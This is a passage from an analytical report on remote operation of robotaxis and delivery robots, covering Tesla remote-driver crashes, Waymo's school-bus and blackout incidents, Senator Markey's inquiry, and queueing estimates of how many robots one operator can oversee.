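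Even a monitor in the driver's seat would have had a difficult job. At 9 mph, a car travels 4.6 m during a takeover time of 1.14 seconds and needs about another 1.3 m to brake. The monitor also has to guess whether the remote operator has seen the obstacle, just as an attendant has to guess what the driving software has detected. The monitor has just asked an expert for help, so they may be inclined to trust that expert. A company that keeps both people needs to tell the monitor to keep supervising after the remote operator takes over.

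The Houston crash happened in May 2026 and became public in July. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was helping it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden stump. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report mentions no safety monitor. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, on the analyst's blog Motorhead (2026), reports that Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January, and counts Houston and the two later crashes as driverless.

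In its narrative, Tesla calls the Houston operator a "remote assistance operator", but the form lists the driver type as "Remote". Under J3016, a person who steers the car out of a dead end is driving it. Tesla also reported that the automated system was engaged in all five crashes. Anyone who relied on that entry alone would wrongly blame the software for a remote driver's mistake.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two August crashes. In Dallas, the car was in a narrow gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV when the operator edged it forward into the SUV. In Austin, the operator was steering the car along an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. Neither car had passengers, and both crashes caused only property damage.

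Tesla files crash reports only after a crash, so every remote takeover in them is bound to have ended in a collision, a fact Lambert stresses. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky these takeovers are.

Remote operators were driving in about 12% of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead had counted by late November. They probably drove a far smaller share of the miles, which would make remote driving riskier per mile than the software. But operators take over in the hardest situations, such as blocked alleys and dead ends, where the software might have done no better. Motorhead also notes that no remote driver appears in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but this is weak evidence about the risk of remote driving, since Waymo says it does not use it.

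All five cars hit stationary objects, which suggests that slow reactions were not the main problem. At 0.4 mph, a car travels only 9 cm during half a second of latency, though that can matter in a very tight gap. At 9 mph it travels 2 m, so delay may have played a larger part in the first two crashes. The reports do not include the latency. Poor judgment of the space around the car is the simplest explanation for most of the crashes, and a faster network would not fix that.

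### The crossing in Songdo

Remote control can also override a safe decision by the software. On the morning of 3 December 2024, a delivery robot and a car collided at a crosswalk in Songdo, a district of Incheon, South Korea. The collision damaged the car's headlamp and door but hurt nobody. Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robot Crashes at Crosswalk on 'Red Light'* gives both sides' accounts.

The car's driver said the pedestrian signal was red but people were crossing anyway. The driver waited for them, then moved off and collided with the robot. The company said its robot waits for a green signal when it crosses by itself. This time, a remote controller had seen people crossing and taken the robot across.

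The controller may have taken the moving pedestrians as a sign that the way was clear, or may not have had a good view of the signal. Either way, the robot would have stayed at the kerb if the company's description of its software is right. The driver also said the company scratched the car a second time while moving the robot away by remote control, which would be another misjudged gap, much like the one in Dallas.

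Some authorities do not let robots cross roads by themselves, and one interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said an operator then has to drive the robot across. The Songdo case shows how such a rule can replace software that reliably obeys the signal with a person who may not. A person may still be better at noticing a driver who is about to run a red light, and a single minor collision cannot show which risk is greater. The company said the robot had not caused an accident since its pilot program began that September, but that record covers only three months.

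A better design would keep some of the software's protections active during remote driving. The robot could refuse to enter a crosswalk on red unless the operator confirmed the override, and its sensors could still stop it before it touched a car. Operators would need to be able to override false alarms, because a faulty sensor may be the reason they took over. Requiring separate confirmation for each override would at least prevent them from unknowingly ignoring a signal.

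### Speed caps

Limiting the vehicle's speed is the simplest way to reduce the harm from a remote driver's mistake. Tesla told US lawmakers that its remote operators can control cars only below 10 mph (16 km/h), according to Samaa TV, which cites TechCrunch. The company said remote control lets it move a car out of an awkward position quickly, without waiting for emergency responders or field staff.

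Waymo's tool is much more restricted. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said that specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) at fixed steering angles to get out of a traffic lane. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the letter, in which Waymo also said that the tool "has never been used outside of training". Fixed angles remove the need for the continuous steering corrections that latency disrupts most.

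With half a second of latency, a takeover time of 1.14 seconds and hard braking, a car needs 9 m to stop from 10 mph and 1.5 m from 2 mph. The slower car has 4% as much energy in a collision. But it takes 22 seconds to reach a shoulder 20 m away, compared with 4.5 seconds at 10 mph, and other traffic could hit it in the meantime.

All five Tesla crashes happened below the company's speed cap. The cap probably helped keep the damage small, but it did not help the operators judge gaps. It would also have done little in Songdo, because a sidewalk robot at 6 km/h is already well below the cap, and even Dilly's top speed of 15 km/h is just under it.

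A 10 mph cap would rule out most roads for companies that want to drive vans remotely for whole trips. The technical case for going faster is that engineers can reduce the delay. *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) argues that ordinary 4G can support remote driving of a real car without special treatment from the network operator. It proposes forward error correction to reduce waiting and buffering. A camera that takes 60 images a second would also help, since it captures a new one every 17 milliseconds.

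Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank were more cautious, judging remote driving safe only below 20 km/h with their video delay of about 200 milliseconds. They expected better streaming to shorten the delay. A shorter delay would support a somewhat higher speed limit, but the driver still couldn't see a stump hidden in the grass or feel the slope.

Delivery robot companies also have to weigh the cost. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said they try to fit as few sensors as possible and will not pay for extra communication equipment just to let an operator drive with low latency. Most participants in the study preferred that the operator give instructions and the software do the driving.

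## Answering the vehicle's requests for help

The driving software keeps control during remote assistance, so a slow answer makes the vehicle wait longer but does not leave it without a driver. The fullest public accounts of remote assistance are the letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Ed Markey in February and March 2026. Most of the seven carry passengers, so much of the evidence here comes from robotaxis. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and Nuro, which developed compact delivery pods, are closer to delivery.

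### From doubt to answer

Suppose a driverless van comes up behind a truck unloading in a narrow street, and the software cannot predict whether the truck will move soon. The van slows or stops, then sends images to an assistance centre with a question or a proposed plan. An assistant reviews them and replies. The software compares the reply with what the van's sensors currently detect, then follows it, waits or rejects it.

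*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of a scene that calls for human judgment. Motional's robotaxi stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If the software then detects an object in the way, the car stays put, according to Motional's letter.

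Waymo's cars sometimes send a request even when the software could confidently proceed, as an extra check. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. For the rest, the average wait is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. The assistant who answers then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

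Assistants therefore see each scene without having watched the minutes that led up to it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its assistants what the software has detected and what it plans to do next, which should help them catch up.

The vehicle also needs a plan in case nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. If Motional's assistants cannot solve a problem, the car stays stopped and the company may send a field team.

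### A yes, a no or a path

A "go" command approves a manoeuvre the software has already planned. The assistant can give it quickly and does not have to judge whether the vehicle will fit through a gap. But it helps only if the software has a workable plan. If the only way past the unloading truck is across the centre line, and the software will not plan that move by itself, the assistant has to draw a path.

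Drawing a path takes longer and has some of the difficulties of remote driving, because the assistant has to judge distances on a screen. The software can catch some of the resulting mistakes. If the path runs through a parked car, the sensors should detect the car and the van should stop. Waymo describes a case in which its software waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

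Assistants also answer factual questions, such as whether a road is closed. These answers are harder for the software to check because it requests them when its own sensors can't settle the question.

Companies prefer these methods to remote driving mainly because the methods tolerate delay. If an assistant takes five seconds to reply to a stationary van, half a second of latency makes the wait 10% longer. A moving van with a remote driver travels several metres during the same half-second. The software also keeps avoiding collisions while the assistant thinks. These methods have a security benefit too. Aurora's trucks have no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder in the assistance system could send bad suggestions but could not drive the truck.

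Tesla is the exception among the seven. Its operators can change a car's route or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they may drive it directly, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less. Even nudging can come close to driving, because an assistant who sent a new two-metre path every few seconds would almost be steering the car.

Without remote driving, remote staff cannot move a vehicle when its software cannot act on their advice. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped sideways during a U-turn in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and drove it into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, and the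 ambulance took another route. The officer could not have driven a delivery pod without a steering wheel out of the way.

### Errors that never reach a person

Remote assistance starts when the vehicle's software flags a situation as uncertain. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, it sends no request, and the assistant never learns that anything has happened. Waymo says its assistants wait for requests rather than watch cars to spot trouble.

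A fault in Waymo's software is an example of a confident error. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the decision to the software and did not mention a remote assistant. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

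Waymo found the cause in October, when engineers analysed a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. That kind of review can correct how the cars behave on later trips, but it happens only after a car has passed a bus.

Some dangers also develop too quickly for the vehicle to ask for help and get an answer. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The girl reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph, a car covers 23 m in three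 seconds, so even a prompt reply would have come too late.

Engineers can set the software to request help at a lower level of uncertainty. People would then see more of its errors, but vehicles would stop more often and assistants would have more chances to answer wrongly. Waymo says its requests per mile have dropped as the software has improved, but they would also drop if the software became overconfident. Only a comparison with crashes and traffic violations could distinguish the two explanations.

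### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He did not write to any sidewalk robot company. His office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines the companies' letters with their answers to his staff's follow-up questions.

| Company | One-way latency | Where assistants work | Driving licence |
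|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Las Vegas | US, except a few people with a physical disability |
| Nuro | 200 ms | US, no sites named | US |
| Tesla | No figure | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, for at least three years |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US staff: licence required; Philippine staff: Philippine licence |
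| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | US, no sites named | US |

Markey's office argued that the range of latencies shows that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established what latency would be dangerous for remote assistance.

Network delay probably does less to make an assistant's answer out of date than the time the assistant needs to think. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 1.25 m during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, but 25 m while an assistant studies the picture for five seconds. The software therefore has to check the scene again before the vehicle moves, however fast the network is. Network delay matters more if a company relies on assistants to stop a moving vehicle.

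Working conditions and training also varied. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and takes them off live requests after a mistake until they complete further training. None of the seven companies published how often its assistants give a wrong answer.

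None of the companies disclosed how often their vehicles receive help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and said that companies measure help too differently for a fair comparison. Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets. Motional described how the mix of its remote interactions had changed, but not how many requests there were. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the interactions in 2022 and about 6% now.

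Waymo also claimed trade secrecy, and said a raw count of requests would reveal little because its software resolves most of them by itself. That objection is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan. That figure would largely answer the objection, and Waymo withheld it too.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo declined to answer in its letter of 17 February, five weeks after one of its assistants had wrongly told a car in Austin that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. No one was hit, so Waymo might not have counted the incident, but Markey's question was meant to uncover events of this kind.

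In his letter to the head of NHTSA, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He asked the agency to investigate, and his office announced a bill with standards for assistants' location and qualifications and for latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What Nuro disclosed

Nuro's reply is the most relevant to road delivery vehicles, although the company now also offers its software to carmakers and passenger services. Nuro writes that its assistants give "limited, structured input" and do not drive. It says it designed the software to override any input that could create a safety risk, and to bring the vehicle to a safe state if the connection fails completely. All the assistants who supervise its US vehicles work in the United States. They need a clean driving record and take regular drug tests.

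Nuro described its total delay as "a few hundred milliseconds", and later gave Markey's staff a one-way figure of 200 milliseconds. It did not disclose how many assistants it has, how long their shifts are or how often its vehicles need them, saying that publishing such details could create security weaknesses or expose confidential information. A city considering Nuro's vehicles could learn from the letter what assistants are allowed to do, but could not estimate how often a vehicle would stand in the street waiting for one.

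Nuro also reported more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents. That total, compared with the 127 million miles covered in Waymo's letter, is too small to show how often rare, serious crashes happen. "At-fault" also leaves out any collision that Nuro blames on someone else.

### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo later wrote that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time and that about half of its assistants are in the Philippines. Contractors help manage the assistants there under Waymo's direct supervision. Those assistants need a valid Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. A team based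 entirely in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex events.

Markey's office objected that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving exam. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, separately asked the Department of Transportation to investigate on road safety and national security grounds, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

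Waymo and Markey's office also disagreed about how much distance affects latency. Waymo said physical distance matters much less than the route data take through the network, and pointed out that its US centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher from abroad. Distance would account for most of that 100-millisecond gap, since Axios puts some of the assistants 8,500 miles (13,700 km) away and light in optical fibre needs about 68 milliseconds to travel that far. But a tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds, so the stronger objection is about whether assistants abroad know US traffic rules well enough. Only error rates for each centre could settle that, and Waymo has not published any.

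### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer to a vehicle's request for help came from Michigan. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus in this situation on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

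The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not explained the wrong answer. High latency, which Markey's office asked about, seems an unlikely cause. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was no longer loading. A still image can also catch a flashing light while it is off.

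Waymo had finished installing its software fix in November 2025. By mid-January, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Shepardson reported that the district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The public accounts do not show how many of these later cases involved a remote assistant.

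### Whether software can reject bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office said the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, and it does, at least for Waymo. The car had already stopped correctly, but it then accepted an answer that conflicted with the flashing lights and stop arms in front of it.

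The law makes drivers wait for stopped buses because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake. Waymo said in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding collisions kept working while its cars drove past stopped buses. That protection might have made a car brake for a child, but it can't prevent a collision when the child appears too late. The software can reject a path that runs into an object it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a scene means, because it asked for help when it was unsure.

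It could still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats the assistant's mistakes as independent of the software's. After the assistant answers "no", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

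A car that drove on every time this happened would pass a bus with active signals in about one case in six. If the software had initially put the chance of active signals at 50%, a "no" from the assistant would lower it to 2%. A sensible rule would therefore make the car keep waiting, or request a second opinion, when an assistant contradicts strong evidence from its sensors.

A wrong "no" was also the more serious mistake in Austin, because it put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus moved off. Around school buses, a company could let one assistant's answer keep a vehicle stopped but require two assistants to agree before it moves. The second assistant should answer without seeing the first reply, or the two are likely to make the same mistake.

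## How many robots one person can watch

One remote worker can cover several robots if the robots can wait safely for help. The number of robots each worker covers at a time, called the robots-per-operator ratio, largely determines how much labour a delivery service saves. It also affects how long a stopped robot stays in people's way.

### Inside a control centre

*Navigating the Last Mile*, a study from the University of Haifa and the Australian science agency CSIRO, draws on interviews with 15 industry professionals from five countries. They described two ways of organising remote oversight. In a layered centre, an observer watches the robots but cannot control them, an operator helps or drives them, and a shift manager supervises the team. In the other arrangement, requests for help join a queue on an "administrator" screen, where a person or a program assigns each one to an operator.

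In a flat centre, the same person watches the robots and helps them. One interviewee described a worker who watches seven robots, receives a stream of alerts and deals with each robot in turn. Flat centres can respond faster because workers don't have to pass requests to each other. But while the worker steers one robot around a parked scooter, nobody is watching the other six. The study could not determine which arrangement works better.

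Operators often follow a script to fix common faults, with steps such as resetting a camera or restarting the on-board computer. One interviewee said frustrated operators sometimes abandon the script and send a field team too soon. That frees the operator for the next request, but the robot has to wait for the team to arrive.

Watching becomes much less useful as the fleet grows. Suppose an observer looks at each robot for three seconds in turn, and the robots move at 6 km/h. With three robots, each travels 10 m in the six seconds between looks. With 20 robots, each travels 95 m in the 57 seconds between looks. The observer will probably notice a robot stuck for a few minutes but will rarely see a collision coming.

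### Ratios that companies use

One interviewee thought one operator for every three robots was customary, and that Starship had reached "1 to 7 or something like that". Another said their company had assigned one operator to each robot until recently. These are individual estimates, and the researchers caution that their small sample may not represent people who work inside control centres. Confidentiality also kept them from learning much about operators' scripts or how often operators call for a field team.

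The companies' own documents are less specific. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US financial regulators, says its software lets one remote supervisor oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously" but doesn't give a number. Serve had 380 employees at the end of that year, about half of them in operations, but that group probably includes depot and field staff, so the headcount doesn't show how many robots each supervisor watches. Starship's claim to operate at Level 4 doesn't show this either.

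Driverless truck and robotaxi companies also tend to keep their ratios private. Senator Markey asked seven of them for any internal policies on the subject. In Aurora's reply, Interiano listed the topics its policies cover, such as training and escalation, but gave no ratio.

Waymo's published figures work out to about 43 robotaxis per assistant. About 70 assistants were on duty for the 3,000 robotaxis that Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. If every request took one minute, the assistants could have answered at most about one request every six miles, though the actual rate of requests may be far lower.

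Baemin has published the clearest figures for sidewalk robots. When its commercial service began in February 2025, one operator could cover two or three robots. The number had passed ten by April 2026 and is now above 20, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026).

| Fleet | Machines per person | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed delivery company, until recently | 1 | Interviewee |
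| Typical delivery fleet | 3 | One interviewee's estimate |
| Starship | About 7 | The same interviewee's estimate |
| Baemin, February 2025 | 2 to 3 | Company |
| Baemin, December 2026 | More than 20 | Company |
| Waymo robotaxis, February 2026 | About 43 | Calculated from company totals |

The figures in the table are not fully comparable. Waymo's assistants answer requests but do not watch the cars, while some delivery workers answer requests and watch the robots. Companies can also count staff in different ways. For example, a layered centre with one observer, two operators and a shift manager for 30 robots has 30 robots per observer, 15 per operator and 7.5 per worker. Including field teams would lower the last figure.

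### Baemin's change from watching to answering

At first, Baemin's operators had to watch their two or three robots continuously. The monitoring system now gives an operator a specific task only when a robot needs help, according to Lee's *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level.

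Even so, the total number of interventions has probably risen. The fleet's autonomous distance grew 125-fold, from 56 km in its first month to more than 7,000 km a month. The average distance per order rose by 17%, so deliveries must have grown roughly a hundredfold. With an eighth as many interventions per delivery, operators would now be handling about 13 times as many a month. This estimate is rough because the service was barely running in its first month, but it suggests that Baemin raised its ratio mainly by ending constant watching, which took up operators' time even when nothing was wrong.

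The company also credits the new monitoring system with faster service. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% even though the robots travelled further. Baemin's newer, faster robot probably helped too.

Many of the robots counted in a ratio of 20 are parked at any given moment, so the ratio is less demanding than it sounds. The fleet runs 14 hours a day, so 7,000 km a month is about 17 km per operating hour. If a robot on a delivery averages 5 km/h including stops, only three or four are on deliveries at a typical moment, though more will be at dinner time. Baemin's entire fleet is just over 20 robots, and its figures don't show that one person could cover 20 robots in constant use.

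The change also reduces safety, because an operator who waits for tasks will not notice a robot rolling towards a hole that its software has missed, while one who is watching three robots might. Lim (2026) reports in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* that Baemin plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul next year. Lifts and lobbies will probably cause new problems, and the robots may need more help at first.

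### What 99.2% of the distance leaves out

Baemin's robots now cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, which suggests that the 99% reported in August was also a share of driving, not deliveries.

The remaining 0.8% of about 7,000 km is still about 56 km a month, the same distance the fleet drove autonomously in its first month. If operators drove all of it at 3 km/h, they would spend about 19 hours a month at the controls. The same distance would cover 8,000 crossings of a 7 m road.

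The share of distance a robot drives autonomously is a poor measure of risk because some metres are much more dangerous than others. Suppose two robots each travel 1 km and drive themselves for all but 8 m, or 99.2% of the distance. An operator uses those 8 m to steer one robot around a rubbish bin on an empty sidewalk and to drive the other across a busy road.

Remote assistance may barely affect the 99.2% figure. An operator who approves a crossing with a "go" command makes an important decision, but if the software then does the driving, a company could record the whole crossing as autonomous. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin did not drive the car at all. Unnoticed mistakes also raise the figure, because if the software takes a robot across on a red light and nobody intervenes, the crossing counts as autonomous.

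A city would learn more from the number of interventions per crossing, and from how long and where robots wait for help. Baemin has published the relative fall in interventions per delivery but not the actual numbers. An eightfold fall could be from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1.

### When requests arrive at random

Suppose one operator covers 20 robots, and each robot sends a help request once an hour on average. Requests arrive at random and take an average of one minute to handle. The handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The operator receives 20 requests an hour and could handle 60, so they are busy a third of the time.

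A request still has to wait if it arrives while the operator is helping another robot. The mean wait is

mean wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the operator could handle per hour. With λ = 20 and μ = 60, this gives 1/120 of an hour, or 30 seconds. The wait then rises much faster than the workload:

| Requests per robot per hour | Operator busy | Mean wait from the formula | Mean wait if stopped robots make no new requests |
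|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 s | 26 s |
| 2 | 67% | 2 min | 1 min 16 s |
| 3 | 100% | Grows without limit | 2 min 47 s |

At three requests an hour, work arrives as fast as the operator can finish it. When several requests happen to arrive close together, the operator has no spare time later to catch up, so the queue in the formula grows without limit. The last column allows for the fact that a real fleet of 20 cannot have more than 20 robots waiting, and that a stopped robot makes no new requests. The service still performs badly at the highest rate, with about three robots standing still at any moment.

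The average also doesn't show how long the longest waits are. At one request an hour, two-thirds of robots get help immediately, but about one in 11 waits more than two minutes. At two requests an hour, about one in three waits that long. This may not matter much on a wide sidewalk, but it matters a great deal if the robot has stopped in the road.

Occasional long tasks increase the mean wait even when the total workload is the same. Suppose 19 out of 20 requests take 30 seconds and the other takes ten and a half minutes, perhaps because the operator has to drive the robot out of a building site. The average task still takes one minute and the operator is still busy a third of the time, but the mean wait rises from 30 to 86 seconds because other robots queue behind the long task. A layered centre can avoid much of this delay by passing long tasks to a specialist.

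The queueing formula shows that a company should assign each operator far fewer robots than a simpler calculation would give. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out", and often estimate it by comparing how long a robot can run alone with how long each intervention takes. If each robot needs one minute of help an hour, that comparison gives a limit of 60 robots per operator. With 60 robots, though, the operator would never be free, and the waits would keep growing.

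Requests wait much less when operators share a pool of robots. If five operators share 100 robots that each make one request an hour, every operator is still busy a third of the time. But a request waits only if all five are busy at once, which happens to about 3% of requests, and the mean wait falls to about half a second. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published the formula for this in 1917 for telephone exchanges, and call centres still use it to plan their staffing. A large company can therefore answer much faster than a small one with the same number of robots per operator. Its operators may know less about each street, though, because the next request could come from any of 100 robots.

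Requiring a person to take part in each decision can greatly increase the number of requests operators receive. Starship robots have reportedly made more than 10 million deliveries and about 200 million road crossings, or roughly 20 crossings per delivery. If an operator had to spend 15 seconds on each crossing, every delivery would take five minutes of human work, and one operator could handle at most 12 deliveries an hour.

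### When every robot asks at once

The formula assumes that robots' requests are independent, but a storm, a faulty update or a network failure can stop many robots at once. If all 100 robots request help at the same time, the five operators finish an average of five requests a minute. The last robot waits about 19 minutes for 95 other requests to be finished, and the average wait is about nine minutes.

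A single operator with 20 robots would also take 19 minutes to reach the last one. Sharing operators shortens waits by sending free operators to robots that need help, but in this case every operator is busy. The last robot's wait depends almost entirely on the number of robots per operator and the length of each task, so a company that doubles the number of robots per operator roughly doubles this wait. Its average wait on a normal day may hardly change, so the company might not notice how much slower its emergency response has become.

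Some measures help without adding staff. Operators can deal with robots in the road before those on wide sidewalks. *Navigating the Last Mile* suggests storing an operator's route around an obstacle so that other robots can use it. A stored route could help ten robots get past the same flooded crossing, but if the operator made a mistake, all ten could repeat it.

### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented case of many vehicles needing help at once involves robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a "concentrated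 spike" that created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion.

The timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than the total. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer, 70 assistants could have handled them in 100 minutes of continuous work, although Waymo may have had a different number on duty in December and those assistants also had to serve other cities. A centre with plenty of capacity over a whole day can still fall behind within minutes if too many requests arrive at once.

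The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The total may include some cars more than once, since it would be half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities as of February 2026. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

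Remote answers could not clear every car, so people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. First responders moved at least two of them. Field teams also have a queue, and it moves much more slowly than the remote one. If each retrieval took 30 minutes, ten crews would need more than three hours to complete all 63.

The formula's assumption that waiting robots do not cause new requests also failed during the blackout. A car that stops for an answer can block the car behind it, which then needs help too. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free cars in a particular order. An assistant who sees only one car's request may not know that another car has to move first. A layered centre could give a shift manager a map of the whole jam and the authority to set the order.

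Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two are closely connected, though, because Waymo's engineers had decided when the cars should request confirmation, which determined how much work reached the assistants. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since become too large for them.

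Waymo paused its service during the blackout and had its cars pull over and park. Afterwards, it began giving them more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue for remote assistance in the next blackout, but people will also check fewer crossings. The effect on safety depends on how well the software handles dark signals and how often assistants used to catch its mistakes.

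The company also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had set up a triage system to prioritise operational problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training. But according to SFCTA, it declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without those figures, the city cannot estimate how long the last car would wait for help in another outage.

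## Customers, passers-by and breakdowns

Even a remote operator who answers immediately cannot carry a bag upstairs or move a parked bicycle. Couriers do these jobs without anyone having to plan for it. When a robot replaces the courier, the work passes to customers, shops, field teams or passers-by.

### At the door

The table compares what happens when an order arrives at a block of flats, assuming the robot has a speaker, a microphone and a usable camera.

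| Task | Courier | On-site attendant | Remote operator | Robot without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the customer's door | Usually can | Can carry the order up, but has to leave the robot | Only if the robot can get there | Only if it can open doors and use lifts |
| Open a jammed lid | Not needed | Can free it by hand | Can send the unlock command again | Can try again |
| Check the recipient | Can look at the person and an identity card | Can do the same | Can ask to see a card through the camera | Can check a phone or code |
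| Help someone who cannot bend or come down | Can hand over the bag | Can hand over the bag | Can give advice or send a field team | Can only wait |

Unlocking the lid by phone shows only that the person has the customer's phone. That is enough for a pizza, but a shop selling alcohol may also need to check the buyer's age.

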